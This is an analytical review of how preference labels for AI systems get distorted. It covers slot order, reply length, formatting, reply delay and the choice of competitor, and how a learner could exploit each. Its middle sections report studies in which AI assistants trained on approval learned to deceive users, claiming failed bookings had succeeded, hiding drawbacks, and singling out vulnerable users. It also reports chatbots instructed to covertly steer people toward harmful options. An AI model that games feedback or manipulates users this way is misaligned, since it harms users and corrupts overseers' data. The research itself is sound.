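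They also tried to talk 11 participants out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more did so only after hearing how a trader could exploit them by selling them the long shot at their high price, swapping it for the likely win they preferred, and buying that back at their low price. The remaining two insisted that both answers reflected their true feelings. The trader's scheme gives people a reason to make their answers agree, but they could do that by changing either the choice or the price. An assistant helping a client resolve the contradiction could influence which one the client changes.

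## How the display of candidate responses shifts human labels

Researchers call an annotator's verdict in a preference comparison a label. Whoever designs the comparison screen decides which replies annotators compare, which reply comes first, how fast the replies appear, and whether annotators may declare a tie. Any of these choices can change the label even when the wording of the question stays the same.

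### First or second place

The evidence on whether people favour replies in one position is mixed. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset for training reward models in which three to five annotators usually judged each pair of replies. Annotators preferred the second reply in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%.

The researchers suggest two explanations. Stronger models may have written more of the second replies, or annotators may have been swayed by the reply they read last. The annotators had also scored each reply for helpfulness, and those scores favoured the second reply by a similar margin, 39.3% to 33.9%. This fits the first explanation, but the annotators could see both replies when they scored them, so position could have affected the scores too.

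Suppose the whole gap came from position. Dividing the undecided tasks evenly gives a split of 52.55% to 47.45%. The natural logarithm of the ratio between those shares, known as the log-odds, is about 0.10. Bradley-Terry scores use the same unit, so the better slot would be worth a tenth of the one-point lead that wins 73% of votes. (Leaving out the undecided tasks raises the figure to 0.13.)

An effect this small hardly matters for one label, but a learner that controls placement can use it in every comparison. If two replies are equally good and one is always shown in the better slot, that reply will win by about 510 votes over 10,000 comparisons, roughly five times the margin that chance typically produces. In the example of plans X and Y, always putting X in the better slot would earn the learner about 0.26 points per person, compared with 2.75 for the loaded wording.

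In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) found much less evidence of a position effect. They collected 90,000 human judgements of chatbot replies in ten Indian languages, with three annotators for each item. For a tenth of the pairs, they added a duplicate with the replies swapped. The majority verdict stayed the same more than 90% of the time on average, and annotators showed no particular preference for either position.

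The two results conflict less than they seem to. If raters always chose the second response in 5.1% of pairs and order made no difference to the rest, the gap between slots would be 5.1 points, yet about 95% of verdicts would stay the same if the order were reversed. Watts and colleagues also included several models that did badly in these languages, which probably made many of the choices easy, and position should matter most when the responses are otherwise hard to choose between.

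Two other figures are only weak evidence that display order has little effect on people's choices. Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, report an order bias of 20% for people, below the 24–25% they calculate for someone choosing at random. But the 20% covers only the more favoured slot, and a lean towards one slot depends on the difference between the two. In the public votes from Compar:IA, a French government website for comparing chatbots, the first slot won 49.94% of the time. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, note that this is consistent with the way the release was balanced, so it may not show whether position on the screen affected votes.

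### When a language model is the judge

Developers often use language models in place of annotators, and the models' verdicts can depend heavily on the order in which the responses appear. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 science articles from the *Guardian* at a fixed length. Four judges then compared the summaries in both orders and had to pick a winner each time. Depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt, the verdict flipped in 24% to 53% of swapped pairs, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random.

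The judges usually favoured the slot next to the article. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 was 52 times as likely to pick the first slot in both orders as to pick the second slot in both orders. When the article came after the summaries, the model was 3.6 times as likely to pick the second slot. Someone could therefore favour a particular summary by moving the article, without reordering the summaries.

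This test was hard because the summaries were nearly paraphrases of one another, and the AI judges date from 2024 and 2025. In the study by Watts and colleagues, where the replies varied more and ties were allowed, a GPT-4 judge was also more than 90% consistent. The difference between people and AI judges is therefore partly due to the tasks they were given. Zarei and colleagues reduced disagreement between judgments made in the two orders by 44–65% by letting the judges answer "equal" and having them reflect on each criterion before deciding.

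### Length and formatting

On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors compare replies from two anonymous chatbots, and their votes produce a widely followed ranking. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the group behind the site corrected that ranking for style by adding terms to the Bradley-Terry rule for differences in length and in the number of headers, lists and bold passages. The length term uses the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum, so 40 words against 20 counts as a large difference and 520 against 500 as a small one.

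Length mattered far more than formatting. An increase of one standard deviation in a reply's relative length raised its log-odds by 0.249, while the formatting features each added 0.019 to 0.031. After the correction, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. *WorldPM* (2025), a study of preference models, also found that length had more influence than formatting.

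Zilinskas and colleagues found a different pattern in about 127,000 French votes, using a model that also included readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary. They compared 116 chatbots and measured each reply as it stood when the user voted. The table shows their results, and those above, as the share of votes a reply would win against an equally strong competitor.

| Advantage | Gain in log-odds | Share of votes |
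|---|---|---|
| Better slot, if position explains the whole gap (Wang and colleagues) | 0.10 | 52.6% |
| Longer reply (LMSYS) | 0.25 | 56.2% |
| Longer reply (Zilinskas and colleagues) | 0.08 | 52.0% |
| More bold text (Zilinskas and colleagues) | 0.10 | 52.6% |
| More varied vocabulary (Zilinskas and colleagues) | 0.16 | 53.9% |

The style rows are for a difference of one standard deviation, but the two studies scaled their measurements differently, so their length figures are only roughly comparable. Longer replies also tend to contain more lists and bold text, which makes it hard to say how much each feature contributes. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, runs a similar ranking. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) gives a raw win rate of 67% for replies that were 2,000 tokens (word fragments) longer than their competitor, compared with 20% for replies that were 2,000 tokens shorter.

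People may have good reason to prefer longer replies, because a long reply may be more complete and a better chatbot may organise its answers more clearly. LMSYS and Zilinskas and colleagues both stress that their data are observational and so can't separate the effect of style from that of the quality that goes with it.

Correcting for style can change a ranking substantially. In the French data, the full correction moved 36 of the 116 chatbots by at least ten places. On the live site, a narrower correction for length and formatting moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with a capability index that doesn't use votes. The correlation was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 after correcting for formatting and 0.635 after the full correction. They found no evidence that the corrected rankings measured capability better, and recommend publishing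 both raw and corrected rankings.

A correction can have a clearer benefit when the aim is to make an AI judge agree with people. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) estimated which reply such a judge would have preferred if both had been the same length. This raised the correlation between the judge's ranking of models and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. But Arena voters like long replies too, so the closer match doesn't show that the new ranking is free of length bias.

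Bold text seems to matter most in short conversations. In the French data, a one-standard-deviation increase in bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning when people voted after a single exchange, but only 3.1% higher odds after a longer conversation. The figure for varied vocabulary was nearly the same in both cases. Users chose whether to continue, so the two groups of conversations may differ in other ways. If the difference is real, a learner could use formatting to influence votes more by asking people to vote early.

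Small biases in the labels can also have large effects on the trained chatbot. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that a model trained to score well on one reward model wrote much longer replies, with more headers, bold text and lists, than those the reward model had learned from. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that biasing less than 1% of the data was enough to introduce a significant preference for particular formats.

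### Tone and speed

There is less evidence on whether a confident tone wins votes. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. This suggests that fluent writing can outweigh accuracy, but the finding doesn't isolate the effect of a confident tone.

Watts and colleagues examined some of the ties in their data and concluded that confidently presented fabrications misled their AI judge more easily than they misled people. When the annotators considered both replies fabricated, the AI judge still picked a winner 87% of the time, compared with 53% for people. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) also found that AI judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety.

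Chatbot Arena later extended its style correction to emojis and emotional tone. Chen, Chiang and colleagues introduced the change in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* after noticing that newer chatbots seemed more expressive. Arena cautions that cheerful replies may also be better. A correction for cheerfulness would also miss wrong answers that are stated calmly and confidently.

Scale AI's users watched both replies load in real time and tended to prefer the one that took longer, even after a correction for length and formatting. Scale AI suggests that people take a longer wait as a sign of more thorough thinking. Lambert similarly notes that a chatbot can seem less intelligent if it replies too fast. When Scale AI corrected for loading time alone, the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons at length before replying dropped from 2nd place to 7th.

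Scale AI didn't delay replies at random, so the slower ones may simply have been better in ways its model didn't account for. If the delay itself affects votes, a learner could easily exploit it by showing the reply it favors a few seconds later, without changing the text.

### Scores, rankings and ties

Scores and comparisons of chatbot replies agree much better than prices and choices did in the betting experiments. In Wang and colleagues' data, the difference between two replies' helpfulness scores correlated at 0.90 with the strength and direction of the preference. But annotators scored the replies just before comparing them, so some of this agreement may come from a wish to be consistent.

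The two methods differ mostly over ties. When two replies had the same helpfulness score, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A comparison can pick up differences that a five-point scale is too coarse to record. The instructions also pushed annotators to choose. Annotators could reject both replies as invalid but couldn't call them equally good, because the researchers wanted to discourage noncommittal answers.

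A developer who wants to show that a new chatbot is no worse than the old one could ask people to score each response, because the scores will often tie. One who wants to show that the new chatbot is better could use a forced choice between the two responses. If people have no real preference, the forced choice will mostly produce noise, but a small advantage in position or formatting can then decide which chatbot wins.

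Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, tested the answer format with a system that learned as it went. They wrote the paper in 2022 but published it four years later. Their 360 participants judged either summaries of news articles or colour adjustments to photographs, and the system used each answer to choose what to show next. Each person used one of six interfaces:

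- a slider for a single result
- a choice between two results, with ties allowed
- a separate slider for each of several results
- a ranking without ties
- a ranking with ties
- a ranking with ties in which people could also show how far apart the results were

People who had to rank results without ties ticked "I don't know" more often than those who could rank two results equally.

Ou and colleagues recommend the last interface, reporting that it produced the highest ratings and estimated preferences for both kinds of task. Their detailed results clearly support this only for photographs. For summaries, its advantage over the other two ranking interfaces was not statistically significant. The system also used different learning methods with different interfaces, which may explain some of the differences in results.

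The photograph results suggest that judging a learner by its own records is risky. The recommended interface produced significantly higher recorded values than the other five, but people who used it did not report significantly greater satisfaction in the questionnaire than those who chose between two results or judged several at once. A learner rewarded for recorded values would choose that interface whether or not it led to photographs people liked more.

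### Choosing the competitor

A reply can also win because its competitor is weak, so a developer who reports only the share of votes won can improve the result by picking weak competitors. A reply that scores two points higher than its competitor wins about 88% of votes. Fitting scores to the votes corrects for weak competitors if they also appear in other comparisons. Otherwise, the votes show only a two-point gap, which could separate an excellent reply from a good one or a poor reply from a terrible one.

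People often pick a winner even when both candidates are bad. In a study by Watts and colleagues, annotators did this for about half of the pairs they thought were fabricated. A learner that offers two bad options and no way to reject them will therefore still collect preferences.

The mix of qualities in a pair of replies can distort labels more than a weak competitor can. Suppose accuracy is worth one point to voters and extra length is worth 1.5. Between two replies of equal length, the accurate one wins 73% of the time. If the accurate reply is always the shorter one, it wins only 38% of the time. From the second set of pairs, a learner whose model has a term for accuracy but none for length would infer that people prefer inaccurate replies, even though every voter values accuracy and answered sincerely.

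In practice, developers choose pairs for more ordinary reasons. Lambert describes a common method that takes the highest-rated of several replies and pairs it with a lower-rated one picked at random. Scale AI always includes the chatbot the user is already talking to. To find an opponent, it first draws up a pool of pairs, giving each a weight proportional to

√(v / N) − √(v / (N + 1))

where N is the number of times the pair has already met and v is the variance of its results. The formula measures how much one more comparison would reduce the uncertainty. If v is the same, a pair that has met four times gets about a hundred times the weight of one that has met a hundred times. The rule takes no account of which chatbot Scale AI would like to win, but a learner with a stake in the result could replace it with one that does.

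### What randomising the order can fix

If a coin toss decides which reply comes first, each reply gets the better slot equally often in the long run, so the learner can't gain by arranging them. An individual answer may still depend on the order. An assistant that shows a traveller two hotels once will sometimes record a preference for one only because it was in the better slot, but the assistant can't choose which hotel benefits.

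Random order also makes replies look closer in quality than they are. The effect is very small when the position effect is 0.10, as in the data of Wang and colleagues, where a true lead of one point appears as 0.998. It can be large with an AI judge that strongly favours one slot. If the slot is worth two points, a lead of one point shrinks to about 0.45 and a lead of three points to about 1.8. Cai and colleagues show that, because leads of different sizes shrink by different proportions, no single set of Bradley-Terry scores will generally fit the averaged results. Their method therefore estimates the position effect separately.

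Tossing a coin to decide which slot a reply appears in does not change its length, formatting, tone or speed. Measuring the effects of these features would take other experiments, such as showing the same content with and without bold text, or delaying a randomly chosen reply. Zilinskas and colleagues call for experiments that vary presentation while keeping the content fixed. Length is harder to test this way, since adding words usually adds content.

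Randomizing the order of candidates does not affect which candidates people see, or whether they are asked to score or rank them. Drawing pairs at random from a fixed pool would stop the learner from matching its preferred reply with weak competitors, but whoever fills the pool can still leave out the reply that people would have liked best.

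## Whether a learned model of people can find and use these effects

Psychologists and pollsters found the effects of wording, order and display by testing ideas on people, but a learner would have to find them in its own records of how people respond. Experiments on human subjects show fairly clearly that a system can steer people when someone gives it that goal. The evidence that a system will start steering people only because training rewards it for their answers is weaker, because most of it comes from simulated users.

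### An adversary trained on a model of people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built a system to steer people's choices. They first trained a neural network on records of people doing a task under ordinary conditions, so that it could predict each person's next choice from what had happened so far. They then trained a second system, the adversary, to steer this response model, and rewarded it when the simulated person did what the researchers wanted. They trained the adversary on the model because training it on people directly would have taken far too many rounds, and then used it with real people.

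In one task, a person chooses 100 times between two squares on a screen and sees after each choice whether it earned a cent. Before each choice, the adversary decides which squares will pay, and it tries to make the person choose one particular square, the target. It must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it can't simply reward the target every time. The network learned from 484 people, and the adversary then played against 157 others, who chose the target 70% of the time.

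In simulations, the adversary rewarded the target several times in a row at the start, until the simulated person had settled on it. It then put the other square's rewards on rounds when the person was unlikely to choose that square, so they went uncollected. One simulated person tended to go back to the target after trying the other square and winning nothing, so the adversary put a reward on the other square in the round immediately after each failed try.

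Every face showed an accurate result, but people still got a false impression. A learner that inferred preferences from these choices by the Bradley-Terry rule would give the target a lead of about 0.85 points (the natural logarithm of 0.7/0.3). If the learner scored ten points more for each recorded choice of the target, the shift from 50% to 70% would raise its average score by two points per choice. That is more than the 1.1 points for the leading questions about National Service, but less than the 2.75 for the invented loaded wording.

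Another task resembles question order more closely. People saw 350 shapes and had to press the space bar for the common kind but not for the rare kind, which made up a tenth of the total. The adversary controlled only when the rare shapes appeared and had no information about how each person was doing. It learned from 770 people, and the 139 people who then faced it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. Both figures exclude anyone who made 32 or more errors. The adversary put more of the rare shapes near the end, when people were more likely to slip. It still had to spread them out, since people would probably have stayed alert through a short burst.

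The last task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, a person received 20 units of money and invested as much as they liked with a partner. The experimenter tripled the investment, and the partner decided how much to pay back. Dezfouli and colleagues trained two adversaries to play the partner, using data from 232 people whose partner had repaid at random. One was trained to earn as much as possible, and it earned significantly more from its 209 human investors than the random partner had. It repaid generously at first, cut its repayments once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the final round. The other was trained to make both sides' earnings equal. With 155 people, it produced a smaller gap in earnings than either the random partner or the selfish adversary. Both adversaries were trained by the same method, so whether the method helped or harmed people depended on the goal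 the researchers gave it.

### How accurate the model has to be

The adversary did worse against people than against its model of them, which chose the target 76.4% of the time. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people in the test may have differed from those in the training data. They also note that, more generally, an adversary pushes people into situations that rarely occur under ordinary conditions, where the model has little training data and predicts poorly. A learner looking for unusual phrasings would have the same problem.

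Steering is also weaker when the model describes the wrong kind of chooser. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against simulated choosers that used Q-learning, the trial-and-error method from the grid experiments with the two parents. This adversary got the Q-learning choosers to pick the target 73.4% of the time, but got the network that imitated people to pick it only 58.1% of the time. The adversary trained on human data got the Q-learning choosers to pick the target only 55.2% of the time.

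The task with two squares comes from a competition that Dan and Loewenstein (2019) announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*. Choice architecture means influencing choices with general psychological principles, such as the importance of first impressions. They use "choice engineering" to mean influencing choices with a quantitative model that predicts the size of each effect. The rules allow about 6 × 10⁴⁶ ways to place the rewards in advance, far too many to test on people, but a model can be used to search for a good one.

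In their simulations, optimising the reward schedule worked better than intuition only when it used the right model of the chooser. An intuitive schedule, which put the target's rewards at the beginning and the other side's at the end, led a Q-learning chooser to pick the target 55% of the time. A schedule optimised for Q-learning raised this to 64%, but one optimised for a different model of choice got only 53%. When the schedule could react to each choice, the right model got 70% and the wrong one 52%.

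These results suggest that an accurate model of the respondent may not be enough, because a learner can use the same figures to discount the effect of each wording or to choose the wording that steers the respondent toward a particular answer.

### Models against intuition

Two papers seem to disagree about who won the competition. The organisers' paper, *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), concludes that choice engineering was the most successful approach. According to AlphaGalileo's *Beyond intuition*, a press release about the paper, the best schedule came from CATIE, a model that combines several tendencies, including following trends and repeating the last choice. But Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, report that their own entry, which they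 based on a psychological hunch, beat all the others.

The likely explanation is that the competition had separate tracks for schedules fixed in advance and for programs that reacted to each choice. The organisers' claim appears to concern the fixed schedules, while the winning hunch-based entry was a program. Even among the fixed schedules, the advantage of modelling was probably modest. *Behind RaCaS*, a post by a member of the hunch-based team, reports that their best fixed schedule reached roughly 64%, which was not significantly different from the winner.

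The RaCaS program relies on people's liking for patterns. At first it rewards every second choice of the target, then every third, and so on up to every fifth. Anyone who tries the other side interrupts the pattern, which resumes only when they commit to the target again. The program places most of the other side's rewards in rounds when the person is collecting one from the target, or in the last few rounds. Among 262 people, 69.8% of choices under RaCaS went to the target, about five percentage points more than under the best fixed schedule.

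People who followed the pattern were trying to win as much as they could, and had 100 chances to notice that the other side also gave rewards. They still won only about 25 on average, which is what they could expect from clicking at random, while those who divided their choices fairly evenly won 28.

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues contrast this with research on nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented. They cite a meta-analysis that found an average effect of only 0.04 standard deviations after correcting for the tendency to publish positive results. RaCaS had an effect of 1.16. The comparison is a little unfair, because the nudges were used in ordinary life and RaCaS in a simple laboratory task where it controlled every reward. But the average nudge is also a poor guide to what a program can do when it reacts to each person's last choice, as a conversational assistant can,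 unlike a printed questionnaire.

RaCaS and the adversary of Dezfouli and colleagues both reached about 70% on this task. The two groups of people may have differed, so these results don't show that the methods are equally effective. But the adversary reached 70% without any built-in information that people like patterns or give too much weight to early results.

Some effects that a machine finds without any model of people still carry over to people. Google DeepMind (2024) altered photographs slightly, so that an image classifier mistook a vase for a cat in one version and for a truck in another. Researchers then showed people such pairs and asked which image was more cat-like. Neither looked like a cat, and people typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily, but their choices leaned reliably toward the image that the classifier mistook for a cat. This is close to a preference comparison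 between two options the person can't tell apart.

### Chatbots with instructions to manipulate

A language model has learned a good deal about persuasion from its training text, so it may not need data from an experiment. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 233 people. Each person considered three imaginary situations, either about purchases or about emotional problems such as a conflict with someone. Every situation had one good option and three harmful ones. For purchases, the harmful options included a product the person didn't need and one they would become dependent on. People rated the options, discussed the decision with an AI agent, and rated the options again.

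The researchers assigned each person to one of three agents. The neutral agent was to help the user. The first manipulative agent had instructions to covertly promote a harmful option, and the second had the same instructions and a list of tactics from the psychological literature.

| Result after the conversation | Neutral agent | Manipulative agent | Manipulative agent with tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
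| Moved to a harmful financial option | 35.8% | 62.3% | 59.6% |
| Moved to a harmful emotional option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Moved to the best financial option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |

The figures in the top row come from the paper's abstract. The results section instead gives 28.3% for the neutral agent and 61.4% for the manipulative one, so the size of the financial effect is uncertain, but it is large in both sets of figures.

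The agent given only a short statement of its goal moved people to a harmful option as often as the agent that also had a list of tactics. In financial conversations, the tactics the second agent used most were pleasant feelings (30% of its responses), diversion (23%) and justification (16%). It made up information in only about 4% of its responses, so a rule against false statements would have left most of its methods available.

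Users' opinions of the agents were a poor guide to which one was manipulative. In the financial conversations, 87% of people found the manipulative agent helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one, and only 13% mentioned signs that the manipulative agent had an ulterior motive. The longer list of tactics raised that figure to 29% without making the agent more effective.

The ratings matter as much as the decisions for a learner that elicits preferences. Before the conversation, the three groups rated the options about equally. Afterwards, people who had talked with a manipulative agent gave higher ratings to the harmful option it promoted and lower ratings to the best one. A system that recorded only the later ratings would infer that these people preferred the harmful option.

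People had nothing at stake in these imaginary situations, and might have been more careful with their own money. The agents also advised them openly, whereas a questioner that has to appear neutral can't argue as freely.

### What training for approval produces

Nobody told the systems in the next group of experiments to manipulate anyone. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had a small language model converse with users played by other language models, which gave it a thumbs up or down. They trained the model to produce more of what got a thumbs up and less of what got a thumbs down, then repeated the cycle with the new version.

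In the booking task, a user asks the assistant to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool always returns an error that the user can't see. Users tend to give bad feedback when they hear about the error. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to act as though it hadn't tried yet, or to talk the user out of going, for example by asking "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"

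This question is structured much like rigged elicitation. The assistant can't satisfy the user's wish to travel, so it steers the user towards wanting to stay at home, which requires nothing from it. It learned this from approval alone, like the agent in the grid that learned to avoid the parent with the unwelcome answer.

In another task, simulated users were deciding whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to try it. As with Bob and the conspiracy theories, the assistant got better ratings by first changing the person's situation. Williams and colleagues accept that the task is unrealistic, since few people would be so pleased so quickly.

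They were more concerned about assistants that single out particular users. In a task resembling therapy, only some users rewarded the assistant for encouraging bad habits. The background information hinted at which ones, for instance by describing a user as gullible or dependent. When only 2% of users could be exploited, the assistant learned to encourage those users' bad habits and give everyone else sensible advice, so the average user would see nothing wrong with it.

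The simulation includes, by design, the weakness that training then exploits. It shows that training can find such a weakness even when it is rare, but not how many real people have it. The starting model was far less capable than current ones, but it had already been through safety training, and the harmful behaviour still emerged within a few rounds.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes a test in which people evaluated a language model's output before and after RLHF, on question-answering and programming tasks whose answers a computer could check. If training had made the model more misleading, people's approval should have risen more than its accuracy did, and they should have accepted more wrong answers. To make the comparison fair, the researchers counted wrongly accepted answers only on problems that both versions got wrong. Williams and colleagues summarise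 the result as evidence that RLHF can lead a model to mislead annotators into giving incorrect feedback. The people were judging whether an answer was right, so their mistakes were about facts and not their own preferences.

### Evidence from real users' feedback

Later work has used feedback from real chatbot users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained to write messages likely to receive a "love" reaction, as predicted by a reward model trained on past conversations. As the developers gave the prediction more weight, the share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2% and then to 2.8%. Users had often left a "love" reaction when ending a conversation, so the reward model had learned to associate the reaction with goodbyes. In some cases the chatbot repeatedly said "Bye!" to someone who had only typed "ok" or gibberish.

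The chatbot had exploited an error in how people's reactions were predicted, and had probably not found a way to make people love its messages, so it would be a mistake to call this manipulation. A learner can similarly raise its expected score either by influencing people or by exploiting errors in its response model, and the score alone doesn't show which has happened. Dezfouli and colleagues could tell the difference because they tested their adversary on real people.

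Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined whether people approve of conversations that may undermine their judgement. They classified conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude by "disempowerment potential", the risk that the user will form false beliefs, adopt value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. The most common severe risk, that of forming false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations.

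In a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average, for all three kinds of risk. People who seemed to have already adopted a false belief also gave more positive ratings. But people who had visibly acted against their values or taken on a judgement that wasn't theirs gave ratings well below average, and many of them had expressed regret. Approval therefore seems to depend on whether people have noticed the harm when they give a rating.

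These figures show only that approval and risk are correlated. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. People who use a therapist-like chatbot may also tend to give higher ratings than people who want help with a spreadsheet.

A higher rating affects training only if the reward model reflects it, so Sharma and colleagues tested that separately. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies from a chatbot, such as telling someone what to value, and generated 32 replies to each. They then selected the reply that a reward model scored highest from increasingly large sets of candidates. This imitates training because choosing from more candidates optimizes more strongly for the score.

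Suppose 40% of the replies are disempowering, and a reward model selects one reply from four. If it always scored disempowering replies highest, it would select one in 87% of cases (1 − 0.6⁴). If it always scored them lowest, it would do so in under 3% (0.4⁴), and if its scores were unrelated to disempowerment, in 40%. The standard reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, was close to this last case, since stronger selection did not change the rate of disempowering replies by much.

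This result is better than raw user ratings would suggest, and it should temper conclusions drawn from the 2024 simulations. Developers don't usually train a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings alone, and the other things they reward may partly offset the incentive those ratings create. But indifference offers no protection if the incentive comes from somewhere else, such as a commission. The language model that classified the replies also sometimes gave different verdicts on replies with no apparent difference, which could have hidden a small preference in either direction.

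### Steering a choice and falsifying a preference

None of these experiments directly shows the whole process of rigged elicitation, in which a learner chooses a question because of the answer it expects and then benefits from the false record.

| Experiment | What the system controlled | What it was after | Who responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares | When each square paid | Choices of the target | People |
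| Purchases and emotional problems | Its advice | An option named in its instructions | People |
| Booking | Its messages | Approval | A language model |
| Questions about how to explain things (Bose and colleagues) | Its questions | A final reply that suited the user | A language model |

People had no prior preference between the two squares that could be falsified. They wanted money, and the adversary misled them about where to find it. The manipulative advisers did change people's stated preferences, but these advisers were following instructions, and the ratings served no purpose for them afterwards.

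The booking assistant comes closest to having the relevant incentive, but its reward came from approval, and it never acted on the preference it had changed. It is also unclear whether its question produced a false answer or a real change of mind, since someone might reasonably decide against New York after hearing about the weather. The user was simulated and had no real trip to take, so there is no way to find out.

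The questioner that began with "You mentioned…" did learn to ask leading questions, but it earned no bonus for recording one preference over another.

A learned model of people could probably find and use these effects. The method of Dezfouli and colleagues needs only records of what people saw and how they responded. An assistant that asks questions collects such records all the time, so it could train on them in the same way, with wordings in place of rewards. The main reason for doubt is the size of the effects. The adversary had 100 rounds to influence each person, while an assistant may ask two questions, and wording effects are often small or differ from one country to another. A learner with many users could still benefit from a small effect, but it would need a lot of data to find it.

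A learner may also have easier ways to raise its score. The booking assistant could lie, and the chatbot trained on "love" reactions could say goodbye. A system with such a shortcut may never discover leading questions, so their absence doesn't show that it would avoid them if the shortcut disappeared. Williams and colleagues used a language model judge to remove problematic conversations from the training data. This helped in some tasks, but in others the assistant learned subtler forms of manipulation that the judge let through.

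## Whether the most informative question can also be a misleading one

The booking assistant learned to talk users out of their trips because its reward depended on their approval. Designers could instead have a learner choose the questions it expects to learn the most from, which engineers call active preference learning. Its questions may still mislead, even though it has no stake in which answer people give and so seems to have no reason to steer them. If its response model is wrong, the question it considers most informative may mislead the learner itself. Even with a perfect model, it may learn the most by showing people a choice that doesn't exist.

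### Measuring what a question teaches

*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) developed a version of this for machines such as self-driving cars. The system shows a person two possible drives and asks which is better. It picks the pair whose answer should rule out the largest volume of candidate reward functions. In a simulated driving task, it found the right reward function faster than methods that did not choose their questions.

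Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, found a flaw in this rule. A question that shows the same drive twice gets the highest possible score, although the answer is random and reveals nothing about the person. In practice the search usually settles on a different question, but it may be almost as useless. For example, a robot that doesn't know how fast someone wants it to move, from 0 to 10 metres per second, might ask them to choose between 4.9 and 5.1.

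They proposed using information gain instead:

IG(q) = H(θ) − Σa P(a | q) · H(θ | a, q)

Here q is the question, a the answer and θ the person's preference. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has none. The same quantity is also a difference between two uncertainties about the answer:

IG(q) = H(a | q) − Σθ P(θ) · H(a | θ, q)

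The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner already knew the person's preference. A good question therefore has an answer that is hard for the learner to predict but easy for the person to give. The table applies this to plans X and Y, with rounded figures.

| Question | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty if the preference were known | Information gain |
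|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording | 1.000 | 0.722 | 0.278 |
| Loaded wording | 0.769 | 0.629 | 0.141 |
| Confusing question that people answer at random | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |

A learner with the right figures will ask the neutral question because it yields about twice as many bits as the loaded one. Under the older rule, the confusing question would score as high as the neutral one, because both split the answers evenly.

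By the measure in the third column, the loaded question is the easiest of the three, since nearly everyone who favours X says so. It ranks lower overall only because the learner can predict the answer too well. Bıyık and colleagues mention that designers could give ease more weight. The loaded question would rank first if ease counted about two and a half times as much.

In simulations, choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning than choosing them by volume removal in all four tasks. The researchers also tested both rules on people, 15 with simulated tasks and 12 with a real robot. Each participant answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had chosen each question. Participants found the information-gain questions easier, and in the two tasks where the researchers checked, they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.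 The researchers had first asked participants to rank each task's features, to encourage consistent answers, so some preferences may have formed during that exercise.

Questions also take up people's time. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's information gain and prove that the learner should stop once no question's gain exceeds its penalty. If the penalty is 0.2 bits, the learner should ask the neutral question about the plans once and then stop, because asking again would yield only 0.18 bits.

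### When the learner misjudges a wording

Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy of the response model limits their method. Suppose the learner believes that 95% of people who favour X will answer "X" to the loaded question, but only 5% of people who favour Y will. The 95% is right, but the 5% should be 60%. The learner expects 0.714 bits from the loaded question, so it chooses it.

Whatever the person answers, the learner becomes 95% sure of it. Since 77.5% of people say "X", its average belief in X rises from 0.5 to about 0.75. The learner got no reward for recording X, yet it chose the loaded wording, as a learner with a stake in X would. A learner with such a stake would consistently favour X, whereas a mistake like this could equally have favoured Y.

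The learner may not detect its mistake easily. Its estimated uncertainty falls by 0.714 bits after every answer, as it predicted. More than half of people would say "X", but the learner could account for this by estimating that about 81% of them favour X. Asking the same people the question again may not help either, because wording that sways someone once may well sway them the same way the next time. A learner that treats consistent answers as accurate ones will rate the loaded question highly.

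### Choosing comparisons for language models

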